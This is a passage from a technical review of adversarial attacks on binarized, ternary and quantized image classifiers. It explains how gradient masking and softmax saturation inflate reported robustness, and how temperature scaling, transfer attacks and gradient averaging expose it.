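Galloway and colleagues suspected a second kind of masking, caused by jumps in the network's output, that scaling does not remove. To illustrate it, they trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs. Binarizing one hidden layer left a reasonable decision boundary, but the derivative had sharp edges and peaks. With twice as many hidden neurons, the derivative was almost useless for choosing a direction. They believe this masking is why even scaled networks resist targeted attacks better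 than full-precision ones. They also argue that binarized neurons give a better decision boundary through regularization, but their evidence is the same toy problem.

### What the transferred examples showed

The last column of the table above comes from a transfer attack of the kind Papernot and colleagues developed. The attack used a substitute, a small ordinary network with 200 hidden units, trained on 150 digits and their variations, all labeled by the target. FGSM examples made on the substitute reduced the unscaled network's accuracy to 39%, half its accuracy under direct attack. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box attack as a warning sign.

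The full-precision network showed the opposite pattern, with 17% accuracy under the direct attack and 73% under transfer. Its true accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 17%, and the unscaled network's is at most 39%. This means the 78% was mostly due to the attack failing. Because both bounds come from one-step attacks, they don't show which network is more robust.

The transfer test also weakens the claim that binarized networks are at least as robust as full-precision ones. Both binarized versions did worse than the full-precision network, so large logits can't fully explain the gap. It closed only with PGD training, after which the largest scaled and full-precision networks both kept over 96% accuracy.

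On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues reported results only for transfer attacks. At a budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual budget, the largest full-precision network kept 22% accuracy and the scaled binarized network 21%. After FGSM training, the full-precision network kept 19% and the binarized network 28%. They attribute this small advantage to regularization.

### Random binarization and the Carlini-Wagner attack

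By the end of the paper, Galloway and colleagues no longer claimed a substantial benefit against one-step attacks from binarization alone. Their main result was for random binarization against the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, which tried to turn each of the 10,000 test digits into each of the nine others. After 100 iterations, the accuracies were:

| Filters in the first layer | 64 | 128 | 256 |
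|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled binarized | 7% | 12% | 22% |
| Randomly binarized | 71% | 57% | 46% |
| Randomly binarized, clean images | 92% | 95% | 97% |

The best full-precision network kept 1.8% accuracy, and nearly all the others were at zero. After 1,000 iterations, the smallest random network had 38% accuracy, compared with 19% for an unscaled binarized network. Galloway and colleagues stress that 1,000 iterations took about a hundred times as much computing time as training the network.

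They attribute this to the problem of stochastic gradients described earlier, in which the network changes at every step and sends an iterative attacker on a "wild goose chase".

That explains why the attack often fails, but it doesn't make the network robust. With no limit on the perturbation, replacing the image with a real picture of the target digit would fool the smallest random network about 92% of the time. The 38% accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the search failed. The drop from 71% to 38% also suggests that the attack was still slowly making progress.

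### The missing attack

An attacker can recover the gradient direction hidden by the random draws by averaging the gradient over many of them before each step, as in EOT. For example, a stored weight of 0.2 becomes +1 with a probability of 60% and −1 otherwise, so a single draw has the correct sign only 60% of the time. The average of many draws approaches 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and with 100 draws its sign is correct about 97% of the time.

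EOT's basic identity holds for this kind of randomness because the probabilities depend on the stored weights and not on the image. It fails for random rounding of activations. But the activations here are still hard step functions, so the attacker needs a straight-through estimator for them in every run. The Carlini-Wagner attack may already do some averaging, since its optimizer, Adam, combines gradients from recent iterations, but this is much weaker than averaging gradients over 100 sampled networks at the same image.

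No one seems to have published this attack on Galloway and colleagues' random networks, but the evidence from similar defenses is discouraging. Athalye and colleagues needed only averaging to defeat the network that randomly set activations to zero. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that averaging is usually the more effective attack when the noise is inside the network.

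The closest test on a quantized network is by Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*. Their network randomly rounds the input and one layer of features to 16 levels (4 bits), rather than using one-bit weights. Accuracy was lower when PGD used 16 random draws per step instead of one. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 70% to 53% at a budget of 0.02 and from 54% to 25% at 0.1. On MNIST, it fell from 44% to 34% at 0.3. The lower figures do not come from a worse classifier, because accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was higher in the 16-draw test (86% compared with 79%). The network still did better than an ordinary one, which had 8% and 6% accuracy at the two CIFAR-10 budgets.

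Galloway and colleagues' own transfer test is more direct evidence, because transferred examples do not depend on the random network's gradients. After PGD training, the random networks kept 56%, 68% and 78% accuracy in the three sizes, while the scaled networks with fixed weights kept about 95% or 96%. Galloway and colleagues concluded that PGD training helped more than randomness here, because it improves the decision boundary instead of confusing the attacker.

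### How later papers reported the claim

Some later papers dropped the qualifications. *Probabilistic Binary Neural Networks* (2018) cites Galloway and colleagues for the claim that binarized networks "are more robust to adversarial examples", but does not mention masking or particular attacks.

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, went further and called binarized networks "intrinsically more robust" than full-precision ones. They extended the experiments to larger datasets, including ImageNet, but used only white-box FGSM, on the grounds that robustness to white-box attacks guarantees robustness to black-box attacks with a similar budget. That would be true of the best possible white-box attack, but Galloway and colleagues had already published a counterexample for FGSM, in which a binarized network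 had 78% accuracy under the direct attack and 39% under the transferred one.

Critics also simplified the paper. Bernhard and colleagues describe its evidence as limited to MNIST and based on random quantization, and *ARBiBench* (2023) states that the claimed robustness came from randomness and that others had shown it to be fake. But the 78% result involved no randomness at test time, and the original paper includes a transfer test on CIFAR-10. The distinction between saturation and randomness matters because they call for different attacks, rescaling the logits for saturation and averaging for random weights. In their own tests of binarized networks on CIFAR-10, Bernhard and colleagues found that quantization offered poor protection.

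### Ternary networks

Results for binarized networks don't necessarily apply to ternary ones, because the zeros change how much an attacker can achieve. In the earlier calculation for a single weighted sum, binarizing bell-curve weights increased the effect of an L∞ attack by about 25%. The ternary threshold that Li and colleagues suggest sets about 42% of the weights to zero, and at the same Euclidean length the effect falls by about 5%. This simple calculation suggests that ternary weights avoid the harm done by binary ones, but it gives no reason to expect much protection.

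The direct evidence is thin and comes mainly from two papers, by largely the same team, that tested one design for small devices. In *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) used QKeras, a quantization library, to train a network with ternary weights and quantized activations. Their method is called "stochastic" because training quantizes a random and growing share of the weights until the whole network may be quantized. They compared the network with two standard benchmarks for small devices, ResNetv1 for images and DS-CNN for speech. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The Boundary attack is a black-box attack that searches along the decision boundary.

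| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square Attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ternary | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetv1 | 85.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| SVHN | Ternary | 95.5% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 91.7% | 97.3% |
| SVHN | ResNetv1 | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Speech commands | Ternary | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
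| Speech commands | DS-CNN | 89.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |

The ternary network appears almost immune to attack. On CIFAR-10 images converted to grayscale, FGSM and PGD did not lower its accuracy at all. Taken at face value, this result is better than that of any adversarially trained network described so far.

The attack settings make this hard to believe. Ayaz and colleagues state a budget of 0.6 in the L1 norm for FGSM and PGD. Spread over the 1,024 pixels of a grayscale image with values from 0 to 1, that is about a seventh of one step on the 0–255 scale per pixel, far too little for a meaningful test. For the Square Attack they state 0.6 in the L∞ norm, which on the same 0-to-1 scale is large enough to turn every image into the same uniform gray. No classifier could then exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. An accuracy of 73.6% means either that the attack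 failed badly or that the pixel values were on a different scale, which would make the budget much smaller than it looks.

The CIFAR-10 attacks also used only 100 images, so a figure near 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for at most 10 iterations, compared with up to 1,000 in Galloway and colleagues' experiments. On speech, DS-CNN's accuracy fell to about 15% under four very different attacks, which may reflect a problem with how it received its inputs. The paper's large reported advantage on speech depends on those figures.

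Ayaz and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the robustness. Jacobian regularization defends a network by adding a penalty to the training loss for large derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. According to the theorem, QKeras includes this defense, layer by layer, because backpropagation computes each layer's derivatives. But backpropagation does this in every network, including the full-precision one they say lacks this defense. Computing a derivative does not make it smaller, and they identify no penalty in the proof that would.

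The follow-up, *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025), repeats the theorem but uses larger test sets, including all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In these tests, ResNetv1 generally did better than the ternary network on CIFAR-10, with and without attacks, which reverses the earlier result. On SVHN, the ternary network did better under FGSM, PGD and the Square Attack but worse under the other three attacks. It kept its advantage on speech.

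These attacks were still weak. The Square Attack in the main comparison ran for only 10 iterations. In a further test on CIFAR-10, PGD took seven steps of 2/255 at budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255. These steps move a pixel by at most 14/255, so the attack could not fully use the two larger budgets.

That further test also compared QUANOS, a defense that mixes several precisions in one network, with a version of the ternary network trained with defensive distillation at a temperature of 50. Galloway and colleagues had recognized the masking effect of this technique in their unscaled networks. The ternary network and its full-precision counterpart both did better than QUANOS, so the advantage can't be due to ternary weights alone. Neither paper reports testing an attack adapted to the rounding or adversarial examples transferred from the full-precision version.

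## Vanishing gradients in binarized networks and the temperature correction

Gupta and Ajanthan, whose paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2022, tested binarized networks with the kind of adapted attack that is missing for the ternary ones. They began with a puzzle. They trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 in three versions: full precision, binary weights only, and binary weights and activations (here called "fully binarized"). Every layer was binarized, including the first and last. They then ran 20 steps of PGD at the common budget of 8/255:

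| Network | Version | Clean | PGD, 1 random start | PGD, 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% |
| ResNet-18 | Fully binarized | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% |
| VGG-16 | Full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| VGG-16 | Fully binarized | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

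The fully binarized VGG-16 used no adversarial training and no randomness at test time. Its 78% accuracy under attack is still far above the 47% for the best defense in the 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues, at nearly the same perturbation budget.

### Which masking checks failed

Gupta and Ajanthan applied three of the usual checks for gradient masking, and two pointed to it. Running PGD for more iterations did not make the attack on the binarized ResNet-18 more successful. Adversarial examples transferred from the full-precision network also fooled the binarized networks more often than PGD examples computed with the binarized networks' own gradients.

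The third check, increasing the budget, showed nothing unusual. They attribute this to the random start. A larger budget allows a larger random first step, which may move some images to a point where the gradient is usable.

They then narrowed down the cause by ruling out stochastic gradients, because the networks contain no randomness, and shattered gradients, because the networks can be trained. The second argument holds when only the weights are binary, since the output still varies continuously with the image. It is weaker when the activations are binary, because the gradient then comes from a straight-through estimator, and successful training shows only that the estimator is good enough for learning weights. The remaining possibility is that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

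### Error signal times Jacobian

By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is a product of two factors:

∂L/∂x = ψ · J, where ψ = p − y

The error signal ψ has one entry per class and is the difference between the softmax probabilities p and the label y, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

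The product of ψ and J is zero if either factor is zero. ψ vanishes when the softmax puts all the probability on the correct class, which is the saturation Galloway and colleagues first noticed in their unscaled networks. J vanishes if no usable derivative gets through the layers.

With two classes, the logit gaps of 5 and 20 from the earlier example give error signals of 0.0067 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The attacker can undo the saturation with temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax. With β = 0.25, the gap of 20 becomes 5. The scaling does not change the predictions, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the original network.

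In ResNet-18, the Jacobian's singular values, the factors by which it stretches input changes in different directions, averaged 35 with binary weights and 8 in full precision. These measurements suggest that the Jacobian was not too small. A network with singular values this large tends to produce large logits, which saturate the softmax.

Gupta and Ajanthan also report the length of the vector of gradient signs, which is √3072, or about 55.4, if no entry is zero. It averaged 43.9 for the network with binary weights. Saturation usually zeroes an image's whole gradient at once, so this average would mean that the attacker had no gradient for about a fifth of the images. That is roughly consistent with PGD's failure on 29% of the images that this network classified correctly.

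### Why β cannot simply go to zero

Scaling affects both factors. The gradient becomes β · ψ(β) · J, so a smaller β strengthens the error signal but shrinks the Jacobian. For the two-class example with a gap of 20:

| β | Scaled gap | Error signal | β × error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 |
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 0.064 | 1.28 | 0.22 | 0.014 |
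| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

At β = 0, the softmax gives each class a probability of one half for every image. The error signal is largest here, but the loss no longer depends on the image.

Even a nonzero β can be too small. With ten classes, a very small β gives all nine wrong classes almost equal weight, so the attack pushes toward all of them at once instead of the nearest one. The effect is visible in CLEVER, the gradient-based robustness estimate described earlier. On the fully binarized ResNet-18, a well-chosen β lowered the estimate from 0.72 to about 0.3, whereas β = 0.01 raised it to 3.16.

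### Two ways to choose β

The first method, Network Jacobian Scaling, sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, which Gupta and Ajanthan estimate from 100 test images. After scaling, J neither stretches nor shrinks signals on average. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, β is about 1/35, or 0.03.

The error signal may still be too small after this step, so the method also keeps the correct class's probability at least ρ below 1. With d classes and a difference of γ between the largest and smallest logits, it is enough that

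β < ln((d − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ) / γ

They use ρ = 0.01, so in the two-class example β must be below 4.6/20 = 0.23, which keeps the correct class's probability under 99%. On the fully binarized ResNet-18, this second condition seems to account for most of the effect, because the average singular value was already 1.11 and the first step alone would have changed little.

The second method, Hessian Norm Scaling, has no such setting to choose. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the image changes slightly. It is close to zero when the loss is saturated, because the loss is then flat, and exactly zero when β = 0. For each image, the method tries 100 values of β and uses the one with the largest Hessian norm for the whole attack. In the two-class example, if the logits are locally linear in the input (as in a ReLU network), the Hessian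 norm is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, and it peaks at β = 0.12.

Neither method takes much time. A one-step attack took 0.015 seconds per image without scaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian method and 0.093 with the Hessian method.

The exact value of β seems to matter little for ordinarily trained networks. For a network with binary weights, Gupta and Ajanthan chose β from the bound alone and varied ρ. Accuracy under attack was 9.61% at ρ = 10⁻¹⁵, 0.04% at 10⁻⁹, and 0.00% at every setting from 10⁻⁵ to 0.5.

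### Why attacks that use only signs benefit

FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so it is not obvious why scaling should help.

One reason is that very small gradients round to zero, as described earlier. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack paper, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), notes the same problem. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) found that gradients round to zero once the gap between the two highest logits exceeds about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. This is also why tuning the step size did not fix PGD on the binarized networks, since multiplying a zero gradient by any step size still gives zero.

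Zeros can't be the whole explanation, however. On the fully binarized ResNet-18, the gradient at the original images had essentially no zero entries, yet scaling still lowered accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. Scaling can also change the gradient's direction. It restores the correct class's logit, which drops out of the gradient when that class's probability rounds to 1, and it changes the relative weights of the other classes. If the logits of two other classes trail the correct class's by 20 and 24, the first has about 55 times the weight of the second. Scaling with β = 0.25 reduces that ratio to 2.7. Yu and Xu studied a network whose robustness standard PGD overestimated mainly because of rounding, and found that attacks became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient.

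They also ran PGD with the scaled gap fixed at different values. The attack worked best with a gap near 1 and got worse as the gap grew or shrank. Higher-precision arithmetic only moved the point at which the attack failed. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the best gap from the current logits and recomputes it before every step. With two classes, the formula gives 1.28, the peak in the table above. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this method improved on a fixed gap of 1 by less than 0.2 percentage points.

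### Results on ordinarily trained networks

With the Jacobian method and otherwise identical settings, PGD broke all the binarized CIFAR-10 networks that Gupta and Ajanthan tested:

| Network | Binary weights, PGD | Binary weights, scaled PGD | Fully binarized, PGD | Fully binarized, scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.98% | 0.00% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | 47.32% | 0.00% | 78.01% | 0.01% |
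| ResNet-50 | 43.14% | 0.00% | 0.49% | 0.23% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.11% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 0.10% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 26.86% | 0.00% | not reported | not reported |

The Hessian method also left 0.00% on all five networks with binary weights and at most 0.45% on the others.

Adversarial accuracy is normally only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but when it is zero, robust accuracy must be zero too. This is the case for the networks with binary weights at 8/255. The full-precision networks also fall to zero at this budget, so the comparison can't show which kind is more robust to smaller perturbations.

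The table also shows that masking depends heavily on the architecture. Full binarization made VGG-16 look very robust, but ordinary PGD worked against ResNet-50 without the temperature correction and needed very little help from it against DenseNet-121.

Scaling also helped other attacks, but did not always bring accuracy close to zero. On the fully binarized networks, scaled FGSM left between 15% and 27% accuracy. Scaled PGD with an L2 budget left up to 9%, though on VGG-16 it reduced accuracy from 85.62% to below 1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, scaled L∞ PGD left at most 2.73% on networks with binary weights, with half the budget and half as many steps.

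### What other strong attacks found

Scaling is only one way around saturation. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss, from the paper by Croce and Hein, avoids the softmax altogether. It divides the gap between the best wrong logit and the correct one by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD from the same paper, which Gupta and Ajanthan ran with this loss. They also tried the gradient-free Square Attack and two slower attacks that look for the nearest decision boundary, DeepFool and the Brendel & Bethge attack:

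| Attack | ResNet-18, binary weights | VGG-16, binary weights | ResNet-18, fully binarized | VGG-16, fully binarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.98% | 47.32% | 8.57% | 78.01% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR loss | 0.00% | 8.23% | 6.32% | 0.38% |
| Square Attack | 0.41% | 1.98% | 21.45% | 16.67% |
| DeepFool | not reported | not reported | 18.92% | 12.12% |
| Brendel & Bethge | not reported | not reported | 0.81% | 0.10% |
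| PGD with Jacobian scaling | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The Square Attack beat ordinary PGD by a wide margin on three of the four networks, which exposed their gradient masking. On the fully binarized ResNet-18, it left 21.45% accuracy, compared with only 0.55% on the full-precision version. This would have misled an evaluator into seeing a real advantage for binarization. Ordinary PGD left less accuracy than the Square Attack on the binarized network, so comparing the two would not have given the usual warning of masking. Binary activations make the network's output jump, which probably hinders the Square Attack's search, though more queries might have helped.

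Jumps may also explain the 6.32% left by Auto-PGD, since Croce and Hein warn that their DLR version can do poorly on discontinuous classifiers. The Brendel & Bethge attack came close to the scaled attack without rescaling, which is independent confirmation. It needs a misclassified starting image and took several hours.

### Saturation without binarization

The temperature correction was applied to defensive distillation before it was applied to binarized networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* examined distillation at a temperature of 100 and found that it raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Dividing the logits by 100 made an earlier optimization-based attack work again. It did not do the same for FGSM, and the paper does not explain why. On binarized networks, by contrast, scaling made FGSM much more effective.

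Full-precision networks can saturate too. Yu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defense called neural level sets, which produces logit gaps in the thousands. Accuracy was 79% under PGD with the usual loss and 40% under their rescaled version, almost the same as under AutoAttack. But rescaling corrects only for saturation. On a network trained with another defense, MMA, it lowered accuracy under PGD from 47.7% to 47.1%, whereas AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.8%.

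The cleanest evidence that large logits alone can create apparent robustness comes from language models. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) enlarged the logits of a film-review classifier without retraining it. Every prediction stayed the same, and so did the classifier's true robustness, but its accuracy under an attack that alters individual characters rose from 20% to 66%. When the attacker rescaled the logits to give realistic probabilities, accuracy fell back to 22%. Shrinking the logits almost to zero also hindered the attack, leaving accuracy at 32%. This corresponds to setting β too close to zero.

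### Networks that need no correction

Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in binarized networks for ImageNet. Full binarization works poorly on that dataset, so these networks usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and multiply each layer's output by scaling factors. Ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded on every image, so temperature scaling could not raise their success rate. This fits the earlier result from Galloway and colleagues, where a small learned factor removed the apparent advantage under FGSM.

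Scaling the logits also cannot help where the Jacobian is zero, because β only multiplies it. Gupta and Ajanthan did not run into this problem in their experiments. They expect the correction to work on networks with a few more bits if these saturate in the same way, but they tested only binarized ones. At 8 bits there may be nothing to correct, since *AERIAL* found no sign of masking there.

*ARBiBench* tested seven other ways of binarizing a ResNet-18, several of them with scaling factors. On CIFAR-10, after ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.03, every binarized network still classified less than 5% of its originally correct images correctly, compared with 8% for the full-precision network. On ImageNet, the same budget reduced the binarized networks to 0%. At 0.003, which is less than one step on the 0–255 scale, the binarized networks did better than the full-precision network, with 26% for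 the plainest and 6–13% for the others, compared with 2% for full precision.

Saturation probably doesn't explain this reversal, because the binarized ImageNet networks were also harder to fool with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which work on the logits and bypass the softmax. Poor straight-through gradients could still be responsible, since both attacks rely on them. The advantage could also be real but come from the training conditions. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the full-precision network was more robust with 6,000 training images per class, but the binarized network was more robust with 1,200.

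## Quantized activation functions as a defense

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, rounded a network's activations to stop attacks and combined this with adversarial training. They reported 79.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 48.70% for adversarial training alone. Researchers who retested the defense a year later attributed the gain to gradient masking, and the original results already contained several signs of it.

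### A tanh followed by rounding

The defense replaces each ReLU with a tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and then rounds the result. For an activation x, the steps are

y = tanh(x)

y′ = y / (2 · max|y|) + 1/2

output = 2 · round((2ⁿ − 1)y′) / (2ⁿ − 1) − 1

Here max|y| is the largest absolute value in the layer's output, so y′ lies between 0 and 1. The last line is the DoReFa quantizer from the first section, with its output rescaled to the range from −1 to 1. With 2 bits, the possible outputs are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. If max|y| is 1, an input of 0.5 gives y = 0.46 and y′ = 0.73, and the output is 1/3. Raising the input to 0.7 leaves the output at 1/3, but raising it to 0.9 changes the output to 1.

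In a second version, Dynamic Quantized Activation (DQA), the network learns the thresholds between levels during adversarial training. A 2-bit activation has three thresholds, t₁, t₂ and t₃. The output is −1 below t₁, t₁ between t₁ and t₂, t₃ between t₂ and t₃, and 1 above t₃.

Rakin and colleagues start from Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that many small changes add up in a weighted sum, and point out that later layers can enlarge the resulting shift. They intended rounding to stop this growth without the strict limits on weights that had greatly reduced clean accuracy in some earlier defenses.

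However, as calculated earlier, rounding does not reduce the average shift if values are spread evenly within their buckets. The tanh limits how far a single activation can move, but it would do that without rounding.

### Warning signs in the original results

For CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on PGD examples and attacked them with a budget of 0.031, using only seven steps for PGD. They also transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained, full-precision VGG-16:

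| Activations | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (ReLU) | 87.59% | 58.16% | 48.70% | not reported |
| 3 bits, fixed thresholds | 84.14% | 73.18% | 63.23% | not reported |
| 2 bits, fixed thresholds | 82.33% | 71.8% | 70.51% | not reported |
| 1 bit, fixed thresholds | 81.43% | 72.9% | 72.4% | not reported |
| 3 bits, learned thresholds | 84.17% | 74.51% | 75.01% | 60.85% |
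| 2 bits, learned thresholds | 85.76% | 76.37% | 79.83% | 60.46% |
| 1 bit, learned thresholds | 83.16% | 76.09% | 77.62% | 49.18% |

On all three networks with learned thresholds, the one-step FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD did. Rakin and colleagues noticed this but did not treat it as a problem.

The transferred examples did far more damage than either. If they had the same budget, the 2-bit network's robust accuracy is at most 60.46%, and the 1-bit network's is at most 49.18%, about the same as the full-precision network's accuracy under PGD. Rakin and colleagues attributed this to VGG-16's large capacity, which they said makes for strong adversarial examples. But a good white-box attack should still do at least as much damage.

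The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled none of the adversarially trained networks. It has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so it should always succeed eventually. Since it failed even on the full-precision network, its settings were probably too weak. ZOO, which estimates one pixel's derivative at a time, fooled the full-precision network on 81.75% of 200 images and the quantized networks on none. Rakin and colleagues wrote that ZOO could not approximate the gradient through the quantization. This describes gradient masking, but they counted the result as evidence of robustness.

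Against models without adversarial training, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, and the average L2 distortion of its adversarial examples rose from 0.12 at full precision to 0.26 at 2 bits and 0.55 at 1 bit. The increase could reflect some real robustness, or the attack may have found needlessly large perturbations because its gradients were poor.

### The retest with a different activation function

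Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in an appendix to *Defensive Quantization* and added a 2-bit network that used ReLU6, a ReLU that stops rising at 6. They trained all three ResNet-18 networks on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. For the black-box test, they transferred PGD examples from a VGG-16 that they had also adversarially trained:

| Network | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
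| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The white-box attack was stronger than the transfer attack on the full-precision and ReLU6 networks, as expected, but weaker on the tanh network. For at least 9% of the test images, the transfer attack found an adversarial example for the tanh network and PGD on the network's own gradients did not. The tanh network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.57%.

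Both quantized networks round to 2 bits, so rounding alone cannot explain why only one of them shows this pattern. The transferred examples, which do not depend on the target's gradients, lowered accuracy by 20.0 percentage points for the tanh network and 19.5 for the ReLU6 network. The two networks differ greatly only when the attacker uses their gradients. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to the tanh.

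The tanh could mislead an attacker who uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the derivative of the rounding with 1 but keeps that of the tanh, 1 − tanh²(x). At x = 1.5, this derivative is only 0.18, so the activation appears to hardly respond to changes in x. But lowering x by 0.7 would drop the 2-bit output from 1 to 1/3, an average slope of nearly 1. These small derivatives multiply over several layers. By contrast, ReLU6 has a derivative of 1 everywhere between 0 and 6, which matches the average slope of its quantized version. Adversarial training may make the problem with tanh worse, because a network can lower its training loss by moving activations to the flat parts of the tanh, where PGD produces weaker examples.

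Lin and colleagues did not test a full-precision tanh network, so the masking could come from the combination of tanh and rounding rather than from tanh alone. They also conclude that simple quantization makes networks less robust, but the white-box results hardly support this. Under attack, the ReLU6 network still correctly classified 62% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and the full-precision network 61%, so the difference in white-box accuracy comes from the difference in clean accuracy.

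### Rounding weights and rounding activations

Bernhard and colleagues separated the effects of weight and activation quantization more systematically. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 1 to 4 bits, without adversarial training, and rounded either only the weights or both weights and activations. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a budget of about 0.03, while Carlini-Wagner and ZOO had no fixed budget. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

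| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

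Rounding only the weights made almost no difference. With 2- to 4-bit weights, accuracy under FGSM rose by up to seven percentage points, but SPSA and ZOO still reduced it to 0%. This is unsurprising because the network's output still varies continuously with the image.

By contrast, Gupta and Ajanthan's networks with binary weights had masked gradients, because large logits saturated the softmax. Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers in full precision. When they quantized only the weights, the logits varied about as much as in the full-precision network. Weight quantization therefore seems to cause masking only when it makes the logits much larger.

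With binary activations as well, the CIFAR-10 network kept 66% accuracy under both FGSM and BIM, so BIM's extra steps did not lower accuracy further. SPSA reduced accuracy to 16% within the same perturbation limit, so the BIM result overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. Carlini-Wagner reduced it to 11%, but its successful examples changed at least one pixel by 0.08 on average, well over the limit for the other attacks.

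Bernhard and colleagues attribute Carlini-Wagner's success to the straight-through estimator. But BIM also needs a substitute derivative to get through binary activations, so the estimator can't fully explain why Carlini-Wagner did better. Carlini-Wagner also works on the logits and is not confined to a small perturbation budget, and softmax saturation probably weakened BIM too.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also sometimes fails against quantized networks. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), this attack and its variant EAD greatly reduced the accuracy of the full-precision networks, but a quantized ResNet-18 only fell from 88.26% to 87.90%. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, and the quantized networks were still vulnerable to salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no gradients.

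### Why ZOO fails on a staircase

ZOO's failure is the most surprising result in the table, because SPSA also uses only the network's outputs and succeeded. On the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, ZOO left 83% accuracy, only four points below clean accuracy, while SPSA left 0%. On SVHN at 2 to 4 bits, ZOO left 93% or 94%, compared with 4–14% for SPSA.

Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to the tiny change that ZOO makes to a single pixel. Suppose the two shifted versions of that pixel move the input of one 2-bit activation by 0.001 in opposite directions. The steps are 1/3 wide, so there is a 99.4% chance that both versions fall on the same step and the estimated derivative is zero. Otherwise the activation jumps by 1/3 over a distance of 0.002, which gives a slope of 167, far above the staircase's average slope of 1. SPSA largely avoids this problem by changing all the pixels at once.

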